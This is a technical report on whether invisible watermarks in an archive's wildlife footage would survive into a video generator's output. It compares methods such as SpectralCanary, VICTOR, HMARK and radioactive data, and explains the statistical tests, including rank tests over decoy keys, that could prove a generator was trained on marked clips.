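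The echo was strongest in the smallest generator, with 5 million parameters, and weakest in the largest, a diffusion model with 222 million, which tended to confuse a delay of 75 samples with one of 76. It was weaker still when Tralie and colleagues trained the diffusion model on clean sound and then fine-tuned it on marked clips, which is closer to what would happen to the archive's footage. The part of each generator that produced the final sound had also trained on marked recordings. If a developer buys or downloads a finished video autoencoder, its decoder will not have trained on the archive's clips and so cannot have learned the mark from them.

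### Shutterstock's logo in generated video

Video generators can learn to reproduce visible logos outside any experiment. After ModelScopeT2V was released in March 2023, Gizmodo noted the Shutterstock logo on many of its videos. New Atlas' *The beautiful, hilarious surrealism of early text-to-video AIs* shows a faint one on a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. The model's training data included WebVid, a set of about 10 million preview clips scraped from Shutterstock's site. Willison (2022) built a search engine for these clips in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*. OSAI Index describes ModelScopeT2V as based on Stable Diffusion, so the logo evidently survived both an autoencoder and training on noisy latents.

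Further training can also weaken a learned logo. The maker of a later model on Hugging Face produced a version of ModelScope "without the watermark" by fine-tuning it on music videos and part of another video collection. Many developers finish training on a small selection of high-quality clips. If the archive's footage isn't among them, this last stage could unintentionally weaken any trace of its watermark.

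### Getty's watermark in Stable Diffusion

The picture agency Getty Images puts a translucent grey banner with its name across the preview images on its website. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a distorted version of this banner, and Getty sued the model's developer, Stability AI, in London. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) is useful for technical as well as legal questions, because the two sides' technical experts agreed on nearly all of the explanation for why the model drew the banner.

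The experts agreed that the model drew the banner because some of its training images had the banner on them. They thought this had probably required many different pictures with the same banner. If one marked picture had appeared repeatedly, the model would have memorised the whole picture, not just the banner. Earlier research had found that image models memorised pictures duplicated between 200 and 3,000 times, but the experts couldn't say whether a watermark would have to appear a similar number of times.

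The prompt mattered a great deal. Getty's team got its banner by including "news photo" in the prompt, and the watermark of its sister site iStock by including "vector art". Ordinary users saw the banner too. One who asked version 2.1 for a Japanese temple garden reported a grey stamp on about half of the images.

Stability's filters gradually made Getty's watermark less common in generated images. From version 1.2 onwards, the developers excluded images that their software rated more likely than not to have a watermark, but enough remained in the training data for Getty's to keep appearing. Before releasing version XL, staff specifically tried to remove Getty's watermarks from the training data. Getty's team then tried 2,600 times to produce a watermark with versions XL and 1.6, without success. Separate experiments eventually produced one watermarked image from XL and three from version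 1.6.

Both experts warned that these tests proved only that the models could produce watermarks, not how often they would. Many of Getty's prompts were captions from its own website, which probably made watermarks more common than in normal use. This bias would matter less to the archive, which only has to show that its mark appears more often than it would by chance, so it could sensibly use captions of its own clips as prompts.

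Getty won very little. The judge found that some of the generated watermarks infringed its trade marks, but Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) explains that this finding was largely limited to particular model versions, ways of accessing the model and types of watermark. She rejected the argument that the model was an infringing copy of Getty's pictures because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), its parameters don't store them. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement* reports that the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal the ruling on copying. The banners were good evidence of what was in the training data, which is what the archive wants from its own mark, but that alone didn't decide the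 copyright claim.

### Why a logo is easier to learn than a faint signal

A logo changes the picture much more than an invisible mark does. Suppose the logo covers 5% of the frame and changes the brightness there by 60 grey levels. Averaged over the whole frame, the squared change is 0.05 × 60² = 180. For an invisible mark of one grey level, it is 1. Training reduces squared error, and for a model that works on pixels, leaving out the logo would add 180 times as much error as leaving out the mark. Training an autoencoder similarly favours preserving the logo and dropping the mark.

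A logo also stays the same from clip to clip. When the noise is so heavy that almost nothing of the clip is visible, the guess with the lowest error is the average of all the training clips that fit the prompt. Suppose *m* of those clips carry a mark of strength *s*, and they make up a share *p* of the total. The mark's contribution to the average is then

- p · s if every marked clip has the same pattern
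- about p · s / √m if every marked clip has its own random pattern

If 10,000 of a million training clips carry a watermark with a strength of one grey level, the marked clips contribute 0.01 grey levels when they all share one pattern and 0.0001 when each has its own.

Both figures are tiny, but a model can do better under lighter noise, where part of the pattern shows through. A generator that learned its training data perfectly would put a shared pattern at full strength into about 1% of its clips, the same share as in the training data. If the clips carried separate random patterns instead, even a perfect generator would produce new patterns of the same general kind, which wouldn't match any of the archive's keys. The archive could then find its mark only if the generator had memorised a particular clip.

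Many learned watermarks fall between these extremes. Recipe hides the same bits in every picture but adapts the pattern to what the picture shows, and small pixel-space models still learned it. AudioSeal's pattern changes from file to file, and the autoencoder also removed most of it, so either could explain why it failed after a single embedding.

The share *p* depends on the prompt, which is probably why "news photo" was so effective. The archive may have supplied a tiny part of the company's footage but a large part of its footage of elephants at waterholes. If a fifth of those waterhole clips carry one shared pattern, the archive is far more likely to find that pattern in the generator's output by prompting for elephants at waterholes than by prompting for cities.

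### From images and music to a video generator

None of the controlled experiments described here trained a video generator. Video could make a watermark easier to learn, because a steady mark appears in every frame of a clip, or harder, because a video autoencoder also compresses across time.

The share of training data that is marked is a bigger concern. Zhao's, Kociszewski's and Kerner's teams trained or fine-tuned on marked images alone, and Epple's team marked half of its clips in the main tests. Suppose the archive's clips make up only 0.1% of the company's training data and the generator reproduces the mark in the same proportion. The archive would then need about 3,000 generated clips to have a 95% chance of getting at least one with the mark. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 30 of those 3,000 clips.

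Most tests on large models also used fine-tuning, because training them from scratch costs too much. Fine-tuning puts the marked material last, when no later data can dilute it, so these tests probably overstate how much of the mark would remain in a finished commercial model. Fine-tuning is also brief, so a mark that a model fails to learn in 10 epochs might still emerge in a much longer training run.

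A generator's size may matter less than expected, at least among models of the same design. WIAR's detection rate in the second generator was 36.1% for a VAR model with 310 million parameters and 37.2% for one with 2 billion. Tralie's echoes were weaker in larger generators, but those generators also worked in different ways. The largest models in the controlled experiments had about 2 billion parameters, and leading commercial video generators may be far larger.

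## Choosing a mark that a model will learn

A model learns a pattern shared by many clips more easily than a different faint pattern in each one. Latent diffusion models lose most ordinary watermarks, so several research teams have used this principle to design marks that shift everything in a collection in the same way.

### One faint picture blended into every image

Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, choose one secret picture, the *canary*, and blend a little of it into every image in a collection. Their software splits both pictures into frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and moves each component of the image slightly towards the canary's:

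marked component = original + α·M·(canary − original)

The strength α is 0.02. The mask M is 1 for the broadest shapes, 0.61 for patterns that repeat every five pixels and about 0.04 for patterns that repeat every two pixels. With these values, if the canary is 100 grey levels brighter than the image across a broad area, the image becomes about 2 levels brighter there.

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5, a latent image generator, on five collections of at most 1,000 marked images each, ranging from cartoon creatures to medical scans. They also fine-tuned matching models on the unmarked originals. They then used a classifier trained on pairs of marked and unmarked images to look for the canary's effect in the generated images. The classifier flagged an average of 92.4% of images from the models trained on marked images, at a threshold that flagged 1% of images from the matching models.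 The lowest figure was 78.9%, for satellite photographs. This is good evidence because the training images for each pair of models differed only in the mark.

Ho and colleagues also compared equally strong marks in low, middle and high frequencies, using the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Low-frequency marks did better than high-frequency ones by 17 percentage points on the cartoons and 89 points on the medical scans. Low-frequency marks also tend to survive codecs and autoencoders better, which gives the archive another reason to prefer them.

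In another experiment, they scrambled the canary differently for every image, which kept its mix of colours and frequencies but destroyed its shapes. The generator still picked up a trace that the classifier could often detect, though less reliably than with one fixed picture. A model can evidently learn the kind of change made to its training images even when the pattern differs in each one. Such a trace would be weaker evidence for the archive, because someone else's footage might have been processed similarly. Even with a fixed canary, the archive should check that its classifier doesn't flag footage marked with other pictures.

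The test conditions also favoured detection. The models made 80 passes through small collections, although the classifier already flagged 73% of images after five passes in one test. Ho and colleagues saved the marked images without lossy compression and didn't mix them into a larger unmarked collection. Random crops, mirror images and colour changes during training lowered detection from 100% to 65.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the cartoons. A developer that crops out logos or mirrors clips could weaken the archive's mark in the same way.

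### What consistency costs

A coarse mark has to be very weak to stay invisible. Ho's marked images averaged 0.989 on *structural similarity* (SSIM), an automatic score where 1 means identical. But the team tested only still images and didn't ask people to judge them. In video, a faint picture that stays in place while the camera pans across the waterhole could look like a smudge on the lens.

A mark that is the same everywhere conveys little beyond its own presence. If the archive gave ten broadcasters copies with ten different canaries, it could tell the copies apart, but each canary would appear in only a tenth of the material used to train a model on all of them. The archive therefore has to choose between a mark that is easier to learn and one that identifies the source of a leak.

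Sharing a mark also makes it easier to uncover, because anyone with enough footage can estimate the mark by averaging the footage. SpectralCanary has some protection because the average also contains broad shapes common to the footage itself, such as bright sky above dark ground. When Ho and colleagues tried to remove the canary by subtracting the average, they removed those shapes too. The most effective attack they tried erased most of the trace but worsened the generated images by more than 25 points on FID, which measures how far a set of images departs from a reference set. A company with plenty of unmarked wildlife footage might estimate the natural average better and do less damage.

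Someone who knows the canary, the strength and the mask can reverse the blending almost exactly. If the archive has to disclose its canary in a dispute, it should use a new one for later releases.

### Radioactive data

The term "radioactive" comes from *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020), which marked photographs so that a classifier trained on them would carry a trace. A classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as "elephant". It first turns the picture *x* into a list of numbers called *features*, written φ(x). For each category it learns a list of weights *w* of the same length, and it picks the category whose weights best match the features.

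Each list can be treated as a direction in a space with one dimension per feature. For each category, the owner draws a secret random direction *u* and alters the pixels of that category's photographs so that their features move along *u*. Starting from an original *x*, the software looks for the marked picture x̃ that gives the lowest value of

−(φ(x̃) − φ(x))·u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

The first term favours movement along *u*. The second penalises changes to the pixels, and the third stops the features from moving too far overall. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The marked photographs had a PSNR of 42 decibels, so the changes were faint.

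When a classifier trains on marked elephants, movement along *u* helps it recognise elephants, so its elephant weights tilt slightly towards *u*. The test measures that tilt with the cosine of the angle between them:

c = u·w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If the classifier was not trained on the marked photographs, *u* is another random direction, and *c* typically lies within about 1/√d of zero, where *d* is the number of features. With 512 features, that is 0.044, so a cosine of 0.01 for one category could easily be chance. But an average of 0.01 across 1,000 categories, each with its own random direction, would be about seven standard errors above zero.

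Sablayrolles and colleagues get a p-value for each category and combine the *k* p-values with a standard formula, Fisher's method:

Z = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

If the classifier was never trained on marked data, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which gives a single p-value for the whole collection. A newly trained network arranges its features differently from the network used for marking, so the method first uses unmarked photographs to work out how one set of features maps to the other.

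In one experiment, classifiers were trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. With 1% of the photographs marked, the p-value was about one in 8 million for the network ResNet-50 but one in 140 for another network, VGG-16. With 2% marked, VGG-16's p-value fell to about one in 31,000. The trace can therefore be strong even when most of the training data is unmarked, but its strength depends heavily on the model's design.

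These tests required the classifier's parameters. When the researchers could see only the classifier's error on each photograph, they compared its errors on marked and unmarked photographs and needed about 20% of the training data to be marked. They had more success when they trained a second network to imitate the classifier's output and tested the copy, which gave a p-value below 0.001 with 2% of the data marked. This method requires a service that returns a probability for every category.

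The mark works partly because it helps the classifier, since every marked elephant picture has been moved in the elephant direction. Sablayrolles and colleagues argue that a classifier doesn't learn an ordinary watermark because the watermark is unrelated to the category. The archive can't reuse the test as it is on a text-to-video generator, which has no list of weights for "elephant" to compare with *u*. But the idea of moving a whole group of pictures in one hidden direction also applies to generators, and HMARK later used it.

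### VICTOR, the closest test on video

*VICTOR* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, applies a different method to classifiers that recognise actions in video. The owner alters a few clips before release, keeps the originals private, and later checks for signs that the suspect model was trained on the altered versions.

The alteration is *procedural noise*, a cloudy texture that software calculates from a formula. Yuan and colleagues make it change smoothly over time and add it to every frame, so that a developer who samples only some frames still gets the noise. No pixel changes by more than 10 grey levels, and every clip keeps its correct label.

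The owner first trains a classifier on its own clips and picks those whose predictions change most when the noise is added. The owner then randomly draws two groups from these clips. It publishes the noisy versions of clips in the *modification group* and the originals of clips in the *reference group*, and holds back the other version of each clip. In the main tests, the modification group made up 1% of the dataset.

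To test a suspect model, the owner submits both versions of each clip and calculates

difference = probability of the correct label for the original − probability for the noisy version

Suppose the archive labels its clips by what the elephants are doing. A model that never trained on them might give "drinking" a probability of 0.80 for an original clip and 0.72 for its noisy version, a difference of 0.08. The average difference would be similar in both groups. The published clips include the noisy versions from the modification group, so for a model trained on them, the difference in that group might shrink to 0.01.

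VICTOR uses the average difference in the reference group as its threshold, but caps it at 0.05 to avoid false alarms. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the differences in the modification group are significantly lower than this threshold. Noise can also make little difference because the model is bad at recognising either version. If both probabilities are lower than chance, VICTOR replaces the difference with a value that counts against an accusation.

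Yuan and colleagues tested three classifiers on each of two public collections, HMDB-51 with nearly 7,000 clips and UCF-101 with more than 13,000. For each combination, they trained ten models on the protected data and ten on other data. VICTOR detected all the models trained on the protected data and produced no false positives in 100 comparisons. Those comparisons reused the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than 100 separate models would be. VICTOR also had a perfect score with TimeSformer, a newer type of classifier, on SSv2, a collection of more than 160,000 clips.

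Two methods designed for still images did much worse when the researchers applied them frame by frame. One detected at most 40% of the models trained on protected data, and the other falsely flagged up to 52% of the models that were not. VICTOR needed fewer than 100 queries for HMDB-51 and about 250 for UCF-101. It also worked when a model returned only its five most likely labels, but was somewhat less accurate when the model returned only one.

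VICTOR's noise may well be visible, since the altered clips had an SSIM of only about 0.80. Detection on UCF-101 was still very accurate when the noise was limited to 6 grey levels instead of 10. With a limit of 2, detection fell to somewhat over 60% for the hardest classifier, and false accusations rose to nearly 20%. However, the archive would have to alter only 10 of its 1,000 hours.

### What preprocessing did to VICTOR

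Every test included the usual cropping and frame sampling. When Yuan and colleagues added random noise to all the training frames, VICTOR still identified every model trained on UCF-101 and at least 90% of those trained on HMDB-51. It also still detected training on SSv2 when they blurred the clips or filtered out fine detail.

Lossy compression didn't stop it either, but that test covered only TimeSformer and SSv2. The paper doesn't specify a codec or bit rate, so the result is hard to compare with tests of watermarks at particular H.264 settings. A cloudy texture of up to 10 grey levels should survive compression better than a typical invisible mark, but might not survive the most severe settings.

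Shorter training weakened VICTOR more. When training stopped after 10 epochs, detection fell to between 30% and 50% on HMDB-51, although it stayed at 100% for two of the three classifiers on UCF-101. These models were also much worse at recognising actions, so a developer would probably not stop early to escape detection. But the drop suggests that VICTOR works best when a model has seen the same clips many times.

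### Why a classifier doesn't settle the matter for generators

In VICTOR, 1% is the share of the owner's clips that carry noise. All the data used to train the suspect model for the task still came from the owner's dataset. If the archive's footage made up 0.1% of a company's collection and 1% of that footage carried noise, one clip in 100,000 would carry noise. Yuan and colleagues didn't test anything close to this.

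VICTOR also does not require the model to reproduce the noise. The owner uploads a clip that already contains it, and the model only has to respond a little differently. A text-to-video generator, however, would have to produce the mark in new clips.

The two methods also depend on different kinds of learning, since SpectralCanary detects a feature common to a whole collection and VICTOR detects familiarity with particular clips. The archive could try something similar to VICTOR on a video generator by measuring how well the generator removes noise from the published and held-back versions of each clip. This would require the model's parameters, or at least its error on a submitted clip, and public video services don't normally provide either. VICTOR is therefore most useful to the archive if the suspect model labels video.

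### Earlier marks for image generators

DIAGNOSIS (2024) bends each picture very slightly and later uses a classifier to look for the same bending in a generator's output. SIREN (2025) trains a pair of watermarking networks using a fine-tuned generator, then marks every picture in the collection. FT-Shield (Cui, Ren and colleagues, January 2025) is another early design for detecting unauthorised fine-tuning of text-to-image models.

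Ho and colleagues reran DIAGNOSIS and SIREN on their five collections, again allowing 1% false positives. DIAGNOSIS detected an average of 13.9% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, although it beat every other method in an ordinary test on the older version 1.5. SIREN averaged 58.9%, but its results ranged from 96.8% on medical scans to 3.9% on satellite photographs. Ho and colleagues developed a rival method and may not have found the best settings for these two. They also didn't test FT-Shield. Still, the large differences suggest that the archive should test a mark on wildlife footage and on more than one generator.

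### HMARK and its conditions

Li and colleagues designed HMARK to carry a payload as well as leave a trace. It uses the *bottleneck* of a diffusion model, the narrowest part of the network, where the features describe what a picture shows more than its exact pixels. HMARK's software turns the payload into a shift Δ, adds it to those features at the last step of generation, and lets the rest of the network draw the picture. The result is approximately

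marked picture ≈ x + B(x)·Δ

B(x) describes how a small change at the bottleneck would alter picture x. The pixel changes therefore differ between pictures, but the shift at the bottleneck is the same for every picture with the same payload, and a model trained on the collection can learn it. In a portrait, the shift may make the person look slightly older or slightly change their make-up.

In the main test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a face generator on marked pictures and compared its output with the original generator's output. HMARK correctly classified 98.57% of the pictures as marked or unmarked and read 95.07% of the payload bits correctly. These figures are averages over clean pictures and pictures with six kinds of distortion, such as blur and JPEG compression.

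The test was much easier than the archive's task in several ways:

- the payload had only 8 bits
- the pictures were faces of 256×256 pixels
- the generator worked directly on pixels, with no autoencoder
- the fine-tuning used 10,000 pictures, all of them marked

HMARK still read 93.73% of a 16-bit payload, but only 68.70% of a 32-bit one. With 32 bits, the share of pictures classified correctly also fell, to 90.71%. Error correction can recover some of the loss. Detection barely changed when the team used only 1,000 pictures, though all of them were still marked.

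A better control is a generator fine-tuned on the same pictures without the mark. HMARK falsely flagged 6.07% of that generator's output, so fine-tuning alone can produce some apparent traces. The bits HMARK read from that output matched only 30.27% of the payload. Guessing would match 50%, so the detector was evidently giving similar answers for many unmarked faces. Li and colleagues take the low match as confirmation that HMARK can't read a valid payload from unmarked output, but if the owner had chosen the opposite payload, with every bit reversed, the same faces would have matched almost 70% of it. Testing decoy payloads would expose such a coincidence.

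Li and colleagues report that Recipe, the older watermark for finished pictures, did no better than guessing after the same fine-tuning. The comparison probably understates Recipe's performance, because their version read only 57.2% of the bits even in freshly marked pictures, while Zhao's team had read nearly all the bits in the output of small pixel-space models.

HMARK acknowledges that its watermark may need additional training for latent diffusion models. The archive would also need a diffusion model that can redraw wildlife footage accurately, and a way to keep the changes consistent from frame to frame. Even then, a mark that changes what a picture shows is a poor fit for documentary footage, because it could mislead a biologist who estimates an elephant's age from the archive's film.

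### How much of the training data has to be marked

Most of these experiments marked all the pictures used for fine-tuning. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of pictures that were marked. Its method, CoprGuard, hides one small picture in the fine detail of every protected image and later uses a neural network to try to recover it from generated images. The table gives the percentage of generated images in which the mark was found. DDIM is a pixel-space model trained from scratch on faces, and the other two rows show Stable Diffusion after LoRA fine-tuning on cartoon creatures.

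| Share of training images marked | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoprGuard, DDIM | 1.2 | 6.0 | 18.6 | 36.2 | 72.5 | 100 |
| CoprGuard, Stable Diffusion | 0 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 28.7 | 59.3 | 100 |
| DIAGNOSIS, Stable Diffusion | 0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 96.0 |

Liu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that CoprGuard works reliably when only 1% of the training images are marked. Their rule flags a model only if its detection rate is at least 5 percentage points above the rate for clean images. With 1% marked, the highest detection rate in any of their tests was 1.2%, so the rule could not have flagged any of those models. The perfect accuracy they report for identifying whole models applies only when at least 10% of the training images are marked.

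A less demanding rule might do better for DDIM. The researchers generated 10,000 images with each such model, so a rate of 1.2% means about 120 detections, and models trained without the mark produced none. But for Stable Diffusion with LoRA, they found no marks in 300 images. So when only a small share of the training data was marked, the mark appeared in the output roughly in proportion to that share or less often.

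CoprGuard's choice to put its mark in fine detail is also a little odd, because Liu and colleagues had found that diffusion models closely reproduce the overall frequency content of their training data but are least accurate in the fine detail. They also had to add a network to repair the damage that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder did to the mark. Fine detail does keep the mark faint, with a PSNR of 35 to 40 decibels, but SpectralCanary's results suggest that a model would learn a coarser mark more easily.

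### The designs side by side

This table lists the shares used in the main results. For VICTOR, 1% is the share of clips with added noise in a dataset that the owner supplied in full.

| Design | What the owner marks | Model type | Share marked | Access needed | Video compression tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | photographs, by category | image classifiers | 1–2% | parameters; about 20% marked with only the model's errors | no |
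| VICTOR | every frame of selected clips | action classifiers | 1% | predictions for uploaded clips | once, codec not specified |
| DIAGNOSIS | slightly bent pictures | latent image generators | 20–100% | generated images | no |
| SIREN | pictures with a learned pattern | latent image generators | 100% | generated images | no |
| CoprGuard | fine detail in pictures | pixel-space and latent image generators | 10–100% | generated images | no |
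| HMARK | what a picture shows | pixel-space face generator | 100% | generated images | no |
| SpectralCanary | broad shapes in pictures | latent image generators | 100% | generated images | no |

Of these, SpectralCanary is the most promising starting point for the archive. It works on finished images, has good results with latent generators, and takes 0.39 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. Marking every frame of 1,000 hours of video at 30 frames a second would take over a year on one machine, but the broad part of the canary could be calculated once and added to each frame, and the work divides easily among machines.

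### No direct test on a video generator

A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained a text-to-video generator on invisibly marked footage and then read the mark from the generator's output. Such an experiment may exist, but the available evidence that a video generator would learn a mark comes from work on image generators, music generators and video classifiers.

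In the closest work on video generators, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned several generators to put the VidMark watermark in all their output, and then read the watermark with more than 99% accuracy. This shows that a video generator can reproduce a faint mark. But they used VidMark's decoder during fine-tuning to guide the generators towards output that carried the mark. A company that scrapes the archive's footage would have no reason to do this, so its generator would have to learn the mark from the footage alone.

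The archive could run the missing experiment on a small scale with an openly available video generator. It would fine-tune one copy on marked shots and another on the same shots without the mark, then compare several thousand clips generated by each. It should first prepare the training shots as a developer usually would, and include mirrored clips in some runs, because SpectralCanary was weakest when training altered the pictures in such ways. If the mark appears when all the shots carry it, the archive can repeat the test with 10% and then 1% of the shots marked, mixing in wildlife footage from other sources.

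## Testing a suspect model

Suppose the archive has released its footage with the same watermark throughout, and the company's video generator is now on sale. The archive prompts the generator, and its detector responds to some of the resulting clips. The archive then has to show how unlikely that response would be if the generator had never trained on the marked footage. Whether it can do this depends largely on what it did before releasing the footage.

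### The steps in order

1. List 1,000 candidate keys and draw one at random.
2. Record a dated commitment to the list before the draw.
3. Lock away the 999 unused keys, together with some unmarked footage from the same shoots to serve as controls.
4. Mark the rest of the footage and release it.
5. When a suspect generator appears, write down the prompts, the number of clips, the scoring method and the p-value that will count as a detection.
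6. Generate the clips from text prompts alone. If the archive gave the generator a marked frame to animate, the mark could pass straight from the frame into the clip.
7. Score the clips with all 1,000 keys and calculate the p-value.
8. Report every test, including those that found nothing.

For the commitment, software can turn the list of keys, plus a long random number, into a short code called a *hash*. Anyone who later receives the list and the number can recompute the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the list, or in practice find another list with the same hash. The archive could lodge the hash with a notary and let the next public lottery result decide which key to use. This proves that the key existed by the date of lodging and that the archive didn't pick it, while keeping it secret. The archive should lodge only one hash, because if it lodged hundreds with different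 notaries, it could later reveal whichever list happened to match the suspect generator.

### Why ordinary membership inference can't supply a false positive rate

If the archive had not watermarked its clips, it could still try membership inference, for example by checking whether the generator imitates them unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such tests can't give convincing evidence against a commercial model, however much the tests improve.

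Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on what a false positive rate means here. If the company trained its generator many times, each time without the archive's footage, the false positive rate would be the share of those generators that the test still flagged. Nobody outside the company can measure this, because they don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain the model. Researchers therefore use substitutes that are easier to measure, and Zhang and colleagues object to three common ones.

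One check is to run the test on material that appeared after the model's training ended. But newer material also differs in other ways. News articles from 2023 mention events that no article from 2016 could mention, so a test may separate the two groups without detecting training. Similarly, newer wildlife footage might come from a sharper camera.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing material from just before and just after the training cutoff, but the result then covers only that short period. The developer may also have scraped the archive's website a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the "before" footage was in the training data either.

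Another substitute is unpublished material, such as earlier drafts of an article or, for the archive, outtakes. Outtakes aren't a fair comparison because an editor publishes the best take. Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues give the example of J. K. Rowling picking her hero's name at random from a list that includes "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it trained on reviews, news and fan pages that use the name.

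Even with perfectly matched material, the archive can misjudge the false positive rate because it has only one model to test. Suppose half of all models trained without the disputed clip do unusually well on it, but never on any other unseen clip. Testing the company's model on other unseen clips would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for the disputed clip is 50%.

Membership inference may still detect training on a disputed item. In a laboratory, researchers can retrain a model without the item and measure the test's error rate directly. A suggestive result might also help the archive decide which company to investigate, but it can't support a claim such as "this test would wrongly flag one company in a thousand".

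*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) also objects that a developer can paraphrase its training text, which keeps the meaning but weakens the signals these tests rely on.

### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, namely random canaries, random watermarks and extracted copies. A canary here is a piece of meaningless random data that the owner inserts before publication. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later check whether a model finds the real number more likely than the alternatives. If the owner drew the number uniformly from a set of possibilities, and the model is independent of the draw, then

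false positive rate ≤ k / size of the set

for a test that reports training whenever the real number ranks in the top *k*.

The archive can apply the same test to its watermark key. It generates 3,000 clips with the company's model and gives each of the 1,000 keys one overall score, such as the average match between its pattern and the clips. If the company never trained on marked footage, the lottery draw had no influence on those clips. The 1,000 scores would have been the same whichever key the lottery had picked. The archive's key therefore had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one with the highest score, and if it does rank first, p = 0.001. (If keys tie, the archive should give its own key the worst of the tied ranks.)

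This works for any generator, even if all 3,000 clips look alike or the detector responds to dark scenes, because the draw is the only source of chance in the calculation. But the decoys must go through the same test as the real watermark. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) makes the same point about text, where an unused watermark's score is meaningful only in the context in which the real one was tested.

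With text watermarks, researchers have often used a standard formula for the p-value instead, which Zhang and colleagues treat as sound. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that the formula's assumption of independence could fail when the model, the documents and the key interacted, so they ranked the real key among a million random ones.

In tests on text, one key was "warm", meaning that it scored high even on models that had never trained on marked text. A video equivalent might be a canary picture with a bright top and a dark bottom, which would match almost any landscape. The rank test allows for warm keys on average, because the archive is unlikely to draw one. But an archive that does draw one may get false positives on multiple generators. It can reduce this risk by scoring all the candidate keys on existing generators and discarding the warm ones before the draw. If it discarded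 high-scoring decoys after the draw, its own key would rise in the ranking and the p-value would be wrong.

### When the generator copies a whole clip

Extraction needs no watermark. If a short prompt produces an almost exact copy of one of the archive's shots, chance is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

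The chance that a model not trained on the archive's clip would reproduce it by coincidence is about one in a million, given 1,000 prompts and a billion equally plausible shots. The plausible shots of an elephant at a waterhole can't be counted, but there are enormously many alternatives to a five-second clip that matches the archive's down to every ear movement and passing bird. There are far fewer for a static view of a famous mountain. Extraction works only if the generator has memorised a particular clip, so failing to extract one is weak evidence that the company didn't use the footage.

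### Publishing one of two versions

If the archive can measure the model's error on a submitted clip, it can also run a test that uses one coin toss per shot. *RepoMark* (2025) describes such a test for auditing models that write code. The owner makes two slightly different versions of each file, publishes one at random and keeps the other private, and later counts how often the model has a lower error on the published version. VICTOR uses published and held-back clips in a similar way.

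If a model never trained on the files, the published version has an independent 50% chance of winning each comparison. Suppose the archive made this comparison for 1,000 shots and the published version won 560 times. The probability of at least 560 wins by chance is about one in 12,000.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, show that such evidence can add up quickly. They reran a stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, that used 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the developer's own version, which was trained on otherwise identical data.

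When the model had seen a document once, testing that document alone detected it only 3.8% of the time, at a 1% false positive rate. But 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at a p-value threshold of 0.05. The same chance required 14 pairs when the comparison model had received the data in a different order, and 87 when the model was compared only with its own earlier version.

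The pairing was essential. The model also improved on scientific papers that nobody had inserted into its training data, because it had trained on similar papers. This improvement was almost twice as large as the extra improvement from inserting a paper. Without the held-back partners, the archive could mistake a model's general improvement at wildlife footage for evidence that the model had trained on the archive's clips.

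### How a valid test goes wrong

A leaked key lets other people add the mark to footage or remove it, so the archive should limit access to the key and record who has had it.

The archive can easily get a false positive by running many tests. Suppose it tries five generators, four sets of prompts and two scoring methods, or 40 tests. If none of the generators trained on marked footage and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p ≤ 0.01 is about 33%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025. But a ranking of 1,000 keys can't produce a p-value below 0.001, so no result could pass. The archive would need at least 4,000 candidate keys, so it's better to start with a longer list. It also has to fix the number of clips in advance, because generating more until the p-value passes the threshold is another way of running many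 tests.

A random key alone doesn't guarantee a correct p-value. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) tested STAMP, another method for marking text, on models that had never trained on the marked documents, and found that its false positive rate could exceed the stated level. This is probably because STAMP, which compares published and private versions of documents, gets its p-value from a standard t-test instead of from the random draw.

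### How many clips to generate

Some tests count detections instead of ranking keys. Suppose the detector flags 1% of clips from generators that never trained on the marked footage and 2% of clips from the suspect. The number of clips needed to tell these rates apart is roughly

n = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the background rate of 0.01 and p₁ is the suspect's rate of 0.02. For a false positive rate of 0.001, z₁ is 3.09. For 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, z₂ is 1.28. The result is

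n = [ (0.307 + 0.179) / 0.01 ]² ≈ 2,400 clips

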